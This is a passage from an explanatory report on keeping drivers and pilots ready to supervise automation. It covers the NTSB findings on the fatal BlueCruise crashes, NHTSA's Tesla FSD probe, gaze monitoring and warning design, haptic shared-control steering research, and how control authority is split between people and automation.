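With a five-second warning, a driver who brakes hard after the average takeover time stops about 7 metres short of the obstacle. Anyone who takes half a second longer hits it. Designers therefore shouldn't time warnings for the average driver. They also have to allow for mistakes, since takeover time usually measures when drivers first act, not whether they act correctly.

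At Level 2 there may be no warning at all, because the car may not have detected the obstacle.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking.

On 24 February 2024, one of these cars was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the spot for about 12 seconds, but neither he nor the car braked or steered.

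The driver had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The camera system warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The camera also recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
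| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It warned him only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count. No single look at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum in US guidelines for in-car devices, but the NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

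The car was also poorly equipped to detect hazards that he missed. Above 65 miles per hour, its adaptive cruise control did not respond to any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not identify the Honda as a hazard.

The NTSB attributes the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It also says the driver understood the system's capabilities and limitations, based on how far he had driven the car and what he told Ford afterwards. That second claim seems too strong. He knew he had to watch the road, but he may not have known that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles at this speed, which the owner's manual didn't mention.

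The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. The driver was travelling at about 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45 when her car hit two stationary vehicles, killing both their drivers. The camera had warned her 26 seconds earlier, and in the last five seconds it recorded her as looking ahead. The NTSB concluded that alcohol, possibly together with cannabis, had impaired her and that she was probably using a phone. The crash shows that BlueCruise would keep working at 27 miles per hour over the limit in a construction zone. It reveals less about supervision, since drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without automation.

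Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. This doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticism, which was about how Ford designed the system.

Crash reports can't show whether BlueCruise is more or less dangerous than its rivals. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes in the federal database, but its cars automatically send crash data to the company. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

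### The investigation of Tesla's supervised driving system

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a different failure to keep drivers ready, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. The system should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

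On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. In this stage, which comes before a decision on whether to seek a recall, NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the news site Electrek, says that the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July. One concerned a 2024 change that reportedly made the poor-visibility alert easier to miss by turning it from red to yellow and removing its sound.

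No recall had been reported by November 2026. That month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths recorded in federal crash filings. The filings don't establish that the automation caused the crashes.

A Texas crash shows why investigators need the car's data as well as the driver's account. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), investigators found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

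### Does losing the sense of agency cause these failures?

As automation increases, people feel less in control and recover less well when it fails. Some researchers therefore propose that feeling less in control causes the poorer recovery. A driver who doesn't feel that they are driving might stop checking for mistakes and be slower to correct them.

Feeling less in control could plausibly make people respond worse, but the two could also decline together without either causing the other. Automation gives people less to do, more reason to trust the machine and less practice, any of which could make them respond worse. Endsley and Kiris explained their results by how actively people processed information, an explanation that doesn't depend on felt control. The NTSB had no measure of how much control the BlueCruise drivers felt.

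Experiments that measured both felt control and performance don't establish whether felt control is linked to successful takeovers. With more help, performance and felt control both rose in Wen and colleagues' dot experiment, but in Collier and colleagues' robot-arm study performance rose and felt control fell. Both teams measured performance while the assistance was working, and establishing the link would require evidence from assistance that fails.

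Researchers could distinguish the explanations by looking for different patterns.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Drivers pay less attention the longer they supervise, even if they distrust the system | Decades of research show that people are poor at sustained monitoring |
| Trust | Drivers wait too long after faultless driving, and respond sooner once they have seen a failure | Some of Victor and colleagues' drivers watched the obstacle and didn't intervene |
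| Lack of practice | People notice the problem promptly but handle it badly | The Air France copilots took over immediately and then stalled the aircraft |
| Lost sense of agency | People who feel less in control respond worse, even with equal alertness, trust and practice | Felt control and recovery both decline with more automation, but this doesn't establish a cause |

Trust is the best-supported explanation for the car crashes. The NTSB cites a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, of people who owned Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more unrelated things while driving. This is only a correlation, and people who like using their phones at the wheel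 may persuade themselves that the car can cope.

A direct test of the agency explanation would change how much control drivers feel and keep everything else the same. For example, one group's car could take bends the way each driver does, while another group's car took them differently but just as safely. After equally long and reliable drives, both cars would fail to respond to an obstacle. If the first group felt more in control and intervened sooner, even though both groups had similar trust in the car and paid similar attention, the result would support the explanation. Without such evidence, designers shouldn't assume that making drivers feel more in control will make them better supervisors.

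### Checking hands and eyes

The cheapest way to monitor drivers is to measure the force they apply to the steering wheel. This shows whether a driver is touching the wheel but not where they are looking, and drivers often don't keep their hands on the wheel as required. The NTSB describes a study of everyday driving in which drivers of cars with this kind of monitoring received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. On the drive that ended in a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, the car detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the automation was on.

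The warning can also come late. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first warning appeared after 15 seconds without force on the wheel. At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in that time. Holding the wheel may help drivers respond faster once they decide to act, but it can't ensure that they notice when they need to.

Gaze cameras come closer to measuring attention, and the NTSB considers Ford's combination of camera and steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone. But the San Antonio crash shows that the rule for turning gaze into a warning also matters. A system that evaluates each glance separately will miss a driver who keeps looking back at a screen. The NTSB has asked Ford to add warnings for accumulated short distractions and to make the system distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

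Designers should also examine how long drivers look at the road between distractions. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB cites, people took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and some crashed. When they looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds to respond and nobody crashed. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in that extra half second.

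Gaze monitoring is worth having because it prevents one kind of failure, but it can't show that a driver is ready to intervene. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study looked at the obstacle and did nothing, and even a perfect gaze camera could not have identified them.

### Escalating warnings

Most systems begin with a mild warning and strengthen it if the driver doesn't respond. In the Ford cars, the first warning, usually a message and a chime, came after the driver had looked away for five seconds. Continuous sound and a vibration followed. If the driver still didn't look up, the car braked to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it could no longer detect the lane markings.

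Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared driving automation systems on sale around 2017. Tesla's system followed its first message with five further stages, with the first beeps after about 15 seconds and a gradual loss of speed after about 30. Volvo's appeared to have a single warning, and Infiniti's appeared to have none. These systems are now old, but they show how differently manufacturers approached the problem of keeping drivers engaged.

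Slowing the car is the most useful part of the sequence, because it reduces the danger even if the driver never responds. The earlier stages can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without keeping them there, and more sound won't fix that. The San Antonio driver received two warnings in the last 30 seconds and was looking at the screen again soon after each. A better system would track earlier warnings and respond more firmly to the next lapse, for example by reducing speed or ending hands-free driving in a controlled way.

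### Giving people something to do

Designers can also return an automated task to the user from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system looked after the engines, and they missed many of its failures. Some then took over the engine task for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had not taken over.

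A car could similarly ask its driver to steer for a few minutes on a quiet stretch of road. This is a promising way to counter boredom, and it gives drivers some practice. But the experiment involved watching engine gauges, so it doesn't show how often drivers would need to take over or how long the benefit would last. Each handover gives drivers another chance to lose track of which mode the car is in, so the car should stop steering only after they have confirmed that they are steering.

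Pilots need practice because their skills can fade when they rely on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their thoughts wander during automated flight did worse on these tasks.

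An occasional hand-flown landing therefore can't preserve all of a pilot's skills. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable, which helps maintain basic handling. Pilots also need to practice navigating and diagnosing faults without the usual automation. Crews should practice handling rare and dangerous situations, such as losing airspeed readings at high altitude, in a simulator, where instructors can surprise them safely.

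### What regulations and safety ratings require

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, including those of the European Union. The system has to monitor whether drivers are holding the wheel and watching the road, and escalate its warnings if they aren't. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car has to stop itself safely. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what the system can do. It doesn't apply in the United States, which still had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring in March 2026, according to the NTSB.

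Since July 2026, the European Union has separately required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers, including during manual driving.

Safety ratings are voluntary but can set stricter requirements. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, requires gaze monitoring for its top ratings. The table compares its October 2025 criteria with the Ford cars that crashed.

| | Ford cars in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
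|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Must detect a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Looking back at the road | A brief glance restarted the count | Only a 2-second look restarts it |
| Phone use | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver's last glances at the road would not have counted as a return to attention under the Euro NCAP criteria. An extra warning might have helped, though two earlier ones had not kept him watching the road.

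In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the hand, and how well it resists misuse. The IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, but a good rating doesn't show that a system will catch every dangerous pattern of inattention.

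### A checklist for designers

Cabrall and colleagues sorted recommendations from research on supervising automation into six areas. The table's third column gives the approximate share of studies with recommendations in each area. The questions are about how each area applies to a Level 2 car.

| Area | Question for the designer | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the supervising role | Could the car assist an active driver, or drive without needing supervision? | Under 5% |
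| 2. Reduce it objectively | Can the system run for less time, on fewer roads or at lower speeds? | 50% |
| 3. Change how it feels | Can the driver share the task, for example through cooperative steering? | Under 20% |
| 4. Train and reward good supervision | Do drivers practise taking over, and does repeated inattention have consequences? | 50% |
| 5. Support the driver's understanding | Do drivers know which hazards the car will ignore? | 70% or more |
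| 6. Use the surroundings | Does the system demand more attention at roadworks or in fog? | 70% or more |

The percentages show what researchers recommend, but they don't measure whether those recommendations work. Areas 5 and 6 may be popular partly because they let manufacturers keep the product and improve it. Victor and colleagues found that explaining the limits didn't prevent drivers from crashing, which is a reason not to rely on area 5 alone.

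Ford had addressed part of area 2 by restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways, and the NTSB praised that restriction. Stricter speed limits would have helped more in Philadelphia. In area 3, designers must ensure that drivers actually share the task rather than feel involved without doing so.

If test drivers still miss hazards after the designer has improved the monitoring, limited the car's speed and explained the system, the designer can either automate less or build a car that can handle those hazards itself.

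## Sharing the steering wheel or control stick with the automation

Designers can keep drivers steering and let the automation help, instead of asking them to watch the automation and step in when it fails. In *haptic shared control*, a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it, so driver and automation steer together and the driver can feel what the automation is doing. The alternative is *traded control*, in which only one of them steers at a time and control passes between them.

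### The forces at the wheel

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (Nm). One newton metre at a steering wheel is roughly the effect of hanging half a kilogram from its rim. The wheel responds to the sum of the torques on it. When it is held at a steady angle, that sum balances the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre:

driver's torque + automation's torque = stiffness × wheel angle

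If the automation pushes left and the driver doesn't resist, the wheel turns left. If the driver pushes right equally hard, the wheel stays at the centre, but the driver feels the automation pushing the other way. Engineers call this a *torque conflict*. The automation can also measure the driver's push, so information passes in both directions.

### Four design choices

Engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands split the design of the automation's torque into four choices, each of which can be changed without changing the others (van Paassen, Boink and colleagues, 2017, *Four design choices for haptic shared control*).

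1. **Reference path.** This is the line the automation steers towards. It could be the centre of the lane, but most people don't drive exactly along the centre, so the Delft engineers prefer a path that resembles human driving.
2. **Strength of feedback.** When the car leaves the reference path, the automation pushes it back. The push grows with the car's distance from the path and with the error in its heading. On the path, it is zero.
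3. **Level of support.** In a bend, the automation supplies some of the torque needed to follow the road, even if the car is exactly on the path. At 0% the driver does all the work, and at 100% the car can take the bend by itself.
4. **Level of authority.** The automation can make the wheel stiffer around the angle it has calculated, so that the driver has to push harder to turn it to any other angle.

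Older systems relied on feedback alone. The driver felt a push only after making an error or when the computer predicted one, and got no help while steering well.

### Steering against the guidance

Suppose a car is in a left-hand bend that requires a wheel angle of 20 degrees. The driver has moved 0.4 metres to the right of the reference path to avoid debris. The wheel's stiffness is 4.2 Nm per radian, or about 0.073 Nm per degree, as in one Delft simulator. The other settings are invented. The automation provides 70% of the torque needed for the bend and adds 2 Nm of feedback for each metre the car is off the path. The example ignores heading errors.

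Holding the wheel at 20 degrees takes a torque of 20 × 0.073 ≈ 1.47 Nm. Support provides 70% of this, or 1.03 Nm, and feedback adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 Nm. The table shows the torque left for the driver.

| Situation | Torque required | Automation's torque | Driver's torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the reference path, wheel at 20° left | 1.47 Nm left | 1.03 Nm left | 0.44 Nm left |
| 0.4 m to the right of it, wheel at 20° left | 1.47 Nm left | 1.83 Nm left | **0.36 Nm right** |
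| Same position, driver straightens the wheel to 10° left | 0.73 Nm left | 1.83 Nm left | **1.09 Nm right** |
| The same, with extra authority of 2 Nm per radian | 0.73 Nm left | 2.18 Nm left | **1.44 Nm right** |

In the second row, the driver is going round a left-hand bend while pushing the wheel to the right. Everything is working, but the automation is correcting a deviation the driver intended.

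In this example, the settings also affect the driver's actual control. Without extra authority, each additional newton metre from the driver turns the wheel by about 13.6 degrees, as in manual driving. Support and feedback shift the starting point but don't make the wheel less responsive. With extra authority, the same added torque turns the wheel by only 9.2 degrees. Feedback also limits the driver, but more slowly, because it keeps pushing for as long as the car is off the path.

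Under traded control, the driver's first firm push would have switched the automation off. The driver would then have had to stop pushing right and apply 0.73 Nm to the left to hold the wheel at 10 degrees left. A driver who reacted late would have swung the wheel too far.

### Reducing the conflict

In *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) tested the Delft design against an older system that used only feedback. Sixteen people drove through bends in a simulator at about 86 km/h. With the new design, driver and automation pushed in opposite directions 2.3 times less often, and drivers used 3.2 times less torque. In right-hand bends, drivers with the older system had to push harder than drivers with no help at all, which would be tiring on a long journey.

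However, the drivers didn't rate the new system as significantly more useful or satisfying. The researchers had also based its reference path on the average driving of the same 16 people, an advantage that a production car wouldn't have.

In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026) found that acceptance rose as they increased support to its full level, while torque conflict fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%. But a driver who lets the automation do everything also produces little conflict and effort, so designers can't use either measure alone to show that a driver is still involved.

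Designers can also reduce conflict by matching the automation's path to the driver's. Ghys (2020) tested this in *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*. In simulations with weak support, a driver who cut corners was in conflict 28% of the time with guidance that swung wide, but less than 1% of the time with guidance that also cut corners. In the experiment that followed, fully personal paths consistently led to less conflict. Some drivers did nearly as well with the average path of people who drove like them, because they adapted to it.

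Drivers didn't necessarily prefer the more efficient paths, which needed less steering. This fits the Tesla driver's complaint that the car took corners safely but not the way the driver would.

### Shared and traded control when the automation fails

George and colleagues compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator to find out which measurements reflect drivers' experience of control and responsibility. The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorized steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, and the drivers could steer but not brake. They repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane to pass slower traffic and return before oncoming vehicles arrived.

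Each driver completed one manual trial, then four with shared control and four with traded control in random order. Under traded control, the automation gave up control when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque. It began to take control back once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them. The researchers had told drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene.

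| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer, by 0.35 |
| Greatest torque applied by the driver | Lower, by 0.57 |
| Number of interventions | Higher, by 1.37 |
| Torque conflict, smoothness, steering reversals, distance from the planned path | No significant difference |

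The reaction times aren't fully comparable. Under shared control, the researchers counted the start of a torque conflict as a reaction, but under traded control they counted a reaction only once the driver had taken authority from the automation. Under shared control, hands resisting the turning wheel could count as a reaction before the driver had noticed anything. However, time to collision, which depends on where the vehicles were, also favoured shared control. This resistance may even have been part of the benefit, since it slows a wrong turn while the driver works out what is happening.

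After each trial, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. Their ratings of control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust were all higher under shared control. The researchers had made no predictions about these differences and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the differences need confirmation. Ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly and were fairly high in both conditions.

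The more torque conflict there was, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions (β = −0.34, p = .001, where β is the slope of the relationship). This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that the data supported. But the car followed a recorded path that never adapted. A well-tuned wheel can therefore make drivers feel understood by a system that takes no account of their intentions, which could lead them to expect too much of it.

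In an exploratory analysis of shared control, more conflict between driver and automation went with higher ratings of control. Drivers who overpower the automation's steering may feel misunderstood but still in charge.

Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control (β = 0.24, p = .014), the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. One possible explanation is that drivers who felt in control may have been complacent and therefore less alert. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their analysis adjusted for the type of control, so complacency could still explain differences between trials with the same type of control. They suggest instead that late reactions required larger corrections, which made drivers notice their own influence more.

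The finding could also be a fluke, since about one false positive in 15 tests would not be unusual. If it holds up, it should concern designers, because a driver who avoided a motorcyclist at the last moment may report feeling more in control than one who corrected the car early.

The drivers' comments help explain the ratings. Drivers said they felt in control when they could override the car easily and always had access to the steering. They felt less in control when the wheel pushed against their intentions, or when they had to readjust after an abrupt change of control. One driver felt less responsible when shared control forced the car into a movement, and another felt less responsible when traded control left them with nothing to do.

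The study doesn't settle which approach is better. The drivers were young, mostly from a university, and spent only about 14 minutes on the main trials. The traded system had no takeover request, and the researchers deliberately kept both systems simple. The automation always performed worse than an attentive human, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the driver makes the mistake.

### Feeling in control while doing less

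In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) studied how a helpful push affects the sense of agency. In their Munich laboratory, 22 people moved a handle to bring a cursor to one of three targets. A motor briefly pushed the handle towards the correct target in one block of trials, towards a wrong target in another, and not at all in a third. The cursor followed the hand after a delay of 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay.

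| Push from the motor | Felt control, from 0 to 1 | Participant's share of the force moving the handle | Average underestimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 0.68 | 77.4% | 78 ms |
| Wrong direction | 0.56 | 80.3% | 47 ms |
| None | 0.76 | 100% | 56 ms |

People reported more control when the motor helped them than when it hindered them, even though they contributed slightly less of the force. This is weak evidence that people accept assistance as their own action when it serves their goal, because the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p < .07) and the direction of the motor's push had no significant overall effect on the time estimates. People reported the most control when the motor didn't push at all.

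A steering push in the wrong direction probably reduces the driver's sense of control more than a push in the right direction increases it. So a designer who can't reliably predict where the driver wants to go should keep the forces small.

### The case for and against sharing

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) starts from a common design guideline that people should interact continuously with automation and keep the final authority. Supporters of shared control argue that drivers who can feel what the automation is doing will learn its limits, stay ready to correct it and keep practising their driving. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those with traded control left it.

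Critics reply that such a badly timed failure is rare, and that sharing has costs on every journey.

Whenever the driver and the automation prefer different paths, the driver has to push against the automation's steering. No system can predict a driver's intentions perfectly, so some conflict is inevitable, and people may switch the assistance off. The automation also can't communicate much through the wheel. In *Exploring shared control in automated driving* (2016), one person played the automation by steering through a second wheel. Drivers understood simple intentions, such as a lane change, but not more complex messages, such as whether the automation was available. They usually interpreted unexpected torque as a failure.

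Drivers may over-rely on steering guidance and offset its safety benefit by driving faster. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, people drove at an average of 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it. Weakening the guidance at higher speeds prevented this increase.

People may get used to the extra torque from the guidance. Petermeijer, Abbink and De Winter tested this in 2015 by unexpectedly switching off the guidance while 32 people were driving in a simulator. Continuous guidance had improved their lane keeping, but switching it off briefly disturbed their steering. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre caused no such after-effect, but people kept to the lane less accurately and were less satisfied than with continuous guidance.

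Sharing control can also make a collision more likely in an emergency. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied emergency steering around a pedestrian in 2020. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies, their results imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when it steers alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak shared guidance. When the automation steered alone, the researchers disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers could not interfere, even to correct a mistake. The advantage of letting the automation steer alone therefore depends on how often it is right.

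Shared control might help after a takeover request, when drivers often steer unsteadily. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, gave 30 people either 5 or 7 seconds to take over at 100 km/h and avoid an obstacle. With shared control, they steered more steadily but passed closer to the obstacle. Torque conflict between the driver and the guidance was greater in the more urgent cases. One likely reason is that the guidance planned every lane change to last four seconds, so it resisted drivers who needed to swerve faster.

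The two sides are partly talking about different situations. The case for sharing is stronger when drivers must correct the automation without warning, as at Level 2, because they can't wait for a handover. Sharing is less necessary in a Level 3 car that gives ample warning and can stop safely by itself, and it would keep the driver from doing something else. Drivers can usually judge the right path in a bend or beside a parked car, but automation may judge it better in the last second before a collision.

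### Production cars that let the driver join in

Some cars on sale already let the driver share steering with the automation to a limited extent. With *cooperative steering*, lane centring stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. *The Haptic Link Enabling Driver-Automation Teaming* describes control methods that also aim to let a driver intervene without fully deactivating the automation.

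Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS surveyed 1,260 US owners of partly automated cars between August 2023 and March 2024. Ford's and Nissan's systems had cooperative steering, but Tesla's and General Motors' didn't. However, General Motors' lane centring resumed by itself once the driver returned to the centre of the lane.

Owners watched videos of their type of car driving on an empty road, passing a pickup truck and trailer close to the lane line, and passing the same truck after it had swerved in and out of its lane. They then said what they would do.

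| Situation | Steering to one side: owners with cooperative steering compared with the others | Keeping both hands off the wheel: owners with cooperative steering compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | No significant difference |
| Truck close to the line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Truck that had been swerving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences, and few owners in any group said they would drive past the truck with no hands on the wheel. For the swerving truck, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners said they would, compared with 7% for Ford and 3% for Nissan. The answers also describe intentions rather than behaviour, and the brands differ in other ways, such as whether they allow hands-free driving and who buys them.

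In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller offers a plausible explanation: drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. However, this reluctance doesn't seem to come from knowing how the system works, since most owners of all four brands believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered. Tesla and General Motors owners who believe this risk steering round something, then letting go and expecting lane centring that is no longer on.

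Only 13% to 18% of owners in each group preferred to be involved, while about two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle things, so having cooperative steering doesn't mean that owners want to steer. Some systems that stay on while the driver steers resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them. The survey didn't measure this resistance, although it may determine whether drivers feel that the system is cooperating with them. Some manufacturers make the wheel resist at first and then quickly yield as the driver continues to turn it.

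In all four systems, even light braking cancelled the assistance completely, and the driver had to switch it on again. Pressing the accelerator overrode it only until the driver released the pedal. A designer could let drivers slow down slightly without losing lane centring, but would have to make clear which functions were still active.

IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* recommends that lane centring encourage drivers to share the steering. This is a reasonable precaution, but it won't keep every driver attentive. Volvo's Pilot Assist required drivers to hold the wheel, yet IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that people ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with it than without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month of using Pilot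 Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

There is no crash evidence that cooperative steering makes cars safer. IIHS compared police-reported crashes of BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022 and found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, though it couldn't tell whether the automation had been on. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. Emergency braking therefore seems to account for most of the benefit. To evaluate cooperative steering, researchers would need to compare crashes of cars whose lane centring stays on when the driver steers with crashes of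 otherwise similar cars whose lane centring switches off.

### Control sticks that pilots can feel

In an aircraft, a pilot may share the controls with another pilot and with the automation. The two control columns of a Boeing 777 are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other's column moves too. The autopilot also moves the columns as it flies. Airbus airliners such as the A320 and A330 instead have two small, unlinked sidesticks, one for each pilot, that spring back to the centre. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the two commands together and a voice warns of "dual input". Either pilot can press a button to take priority.

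Leaving the two pilots' sticks unlinked saves space and weight, but prevents each pilot from feeling the other's inputs. During the stall of Air France flight 447, the copilot in the right-hand seat pulled his stick back for much of the descent, and the pilot beside him couldn't feel it.

Force-feedback sidesticks, also called active sidesticks, can restore that information. Motors move each stick to match the other stick or the autopilot's commands. Gulfstream's G500 business jet, certified in 2018, has linked active sidesticks. A pilot can feel a colleague's input through them without looking across the cockpit, but still has to recognise when that input is a mistake. The Asiana crew had linked columns, and thrust levers that the autothrottle normally moved, but still noticed the loss of speed too late.

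Designers can also use stick forces to signal the limits of safe flight. Many aircraft already shake the control column when a stall is near. In their 2020 paper *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen and colleagues at Delft described a sidestick that gives a distinct force as the aircraft approaches a limit and becomes stiffer in the direction that would bring the aircraft closer to it. At low speed the stick shakes, and if the pilot has to lower the nose, it moves forward to show the necessary input. When the aircraft flies too fast, the stick follows the automation's command to raise the nose. The pilot can then feel what envelope protection is doing instead of finding that a command has had no effect.

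Such a stick is only as reliable as its sensors. The Air France aircraft's airspeed probes were blocked, so any stick force based on airspeed could have been missing or misleading when the copilots most needed guidance.

In *Haptic Interface for UAV Collision Avoidance* (2007), Lam, Mulder and van Paassen tested a sidestick whose forces guided the operator of a simulated, remotely piloted helicopter away from obstacles. The forces reduced collisions but increased the operator's workload. The operator couldn't feel the aircraft move, so the benefit may be smaller for a pilot on board.

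One way to limit the extra work is to let operators adjust the guidance through the stick itself. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues had eight people test a system in which grip force set the automation's level of authority. They propose it as an intuitive manual override if the guidance malfunctions. Before using it in a cockpit, designers would have to check whether pilots who tighten their grip out of fright change the guidance unintentionally.

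## Deciding who can take control from whom

When a driver and a steering motor push in opposite directions, the wheel can't follow both. Designers settle such conflicts in advance by assigning authority. They decide who may start a change of control, who may refuse it, and whose command takes priority if the two still conflict. Garmin's Autoland, for example, took control of the King Air without requiring the crew's consent, but the crew could refuse by cancelling it, and the automation could not override them.

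| Change of control | Who may start it | Who may refuse it | Whose command wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Autoland | Automation, or anyone who presses the button | Pilot, by cancelling | Pilot |
| Hard envelope protection | Automation | Nobody, in normal operation | Automation |
| Soft envelope protection | Automation | Pilot, by using more force | Pilot |
| Automatic emergency braking | Car | Usually the driver, by a deliberate action | Depends on the car |
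| Accelerator override at Level 2 | Driver | Usually nobody | Driver, but perhaps only over speed |
| Level 3 takeover request | Car | Nobody, though the driver can ignore it | The car stops itself if the driver doesn't respond |

Being able to refuse a car's interventions may affect how much control drivers feel, as well as how much authority they have. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, an article on how people experience acting with machines, describes experiments in which people felt less agency when ordered to act than when they chose freely, and more agency when they had more options. Neither finding comes from a study of vehicles, so it is only a reasonable guess that drivers feel more in control of a car whose interventions they can decline.

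### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Airbus uses hard envelope protection. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or slowing the aircraft into a stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. A pilot who banks beyond about 35 degrees feels the control wheel resist, but can bank further by turning it harder.

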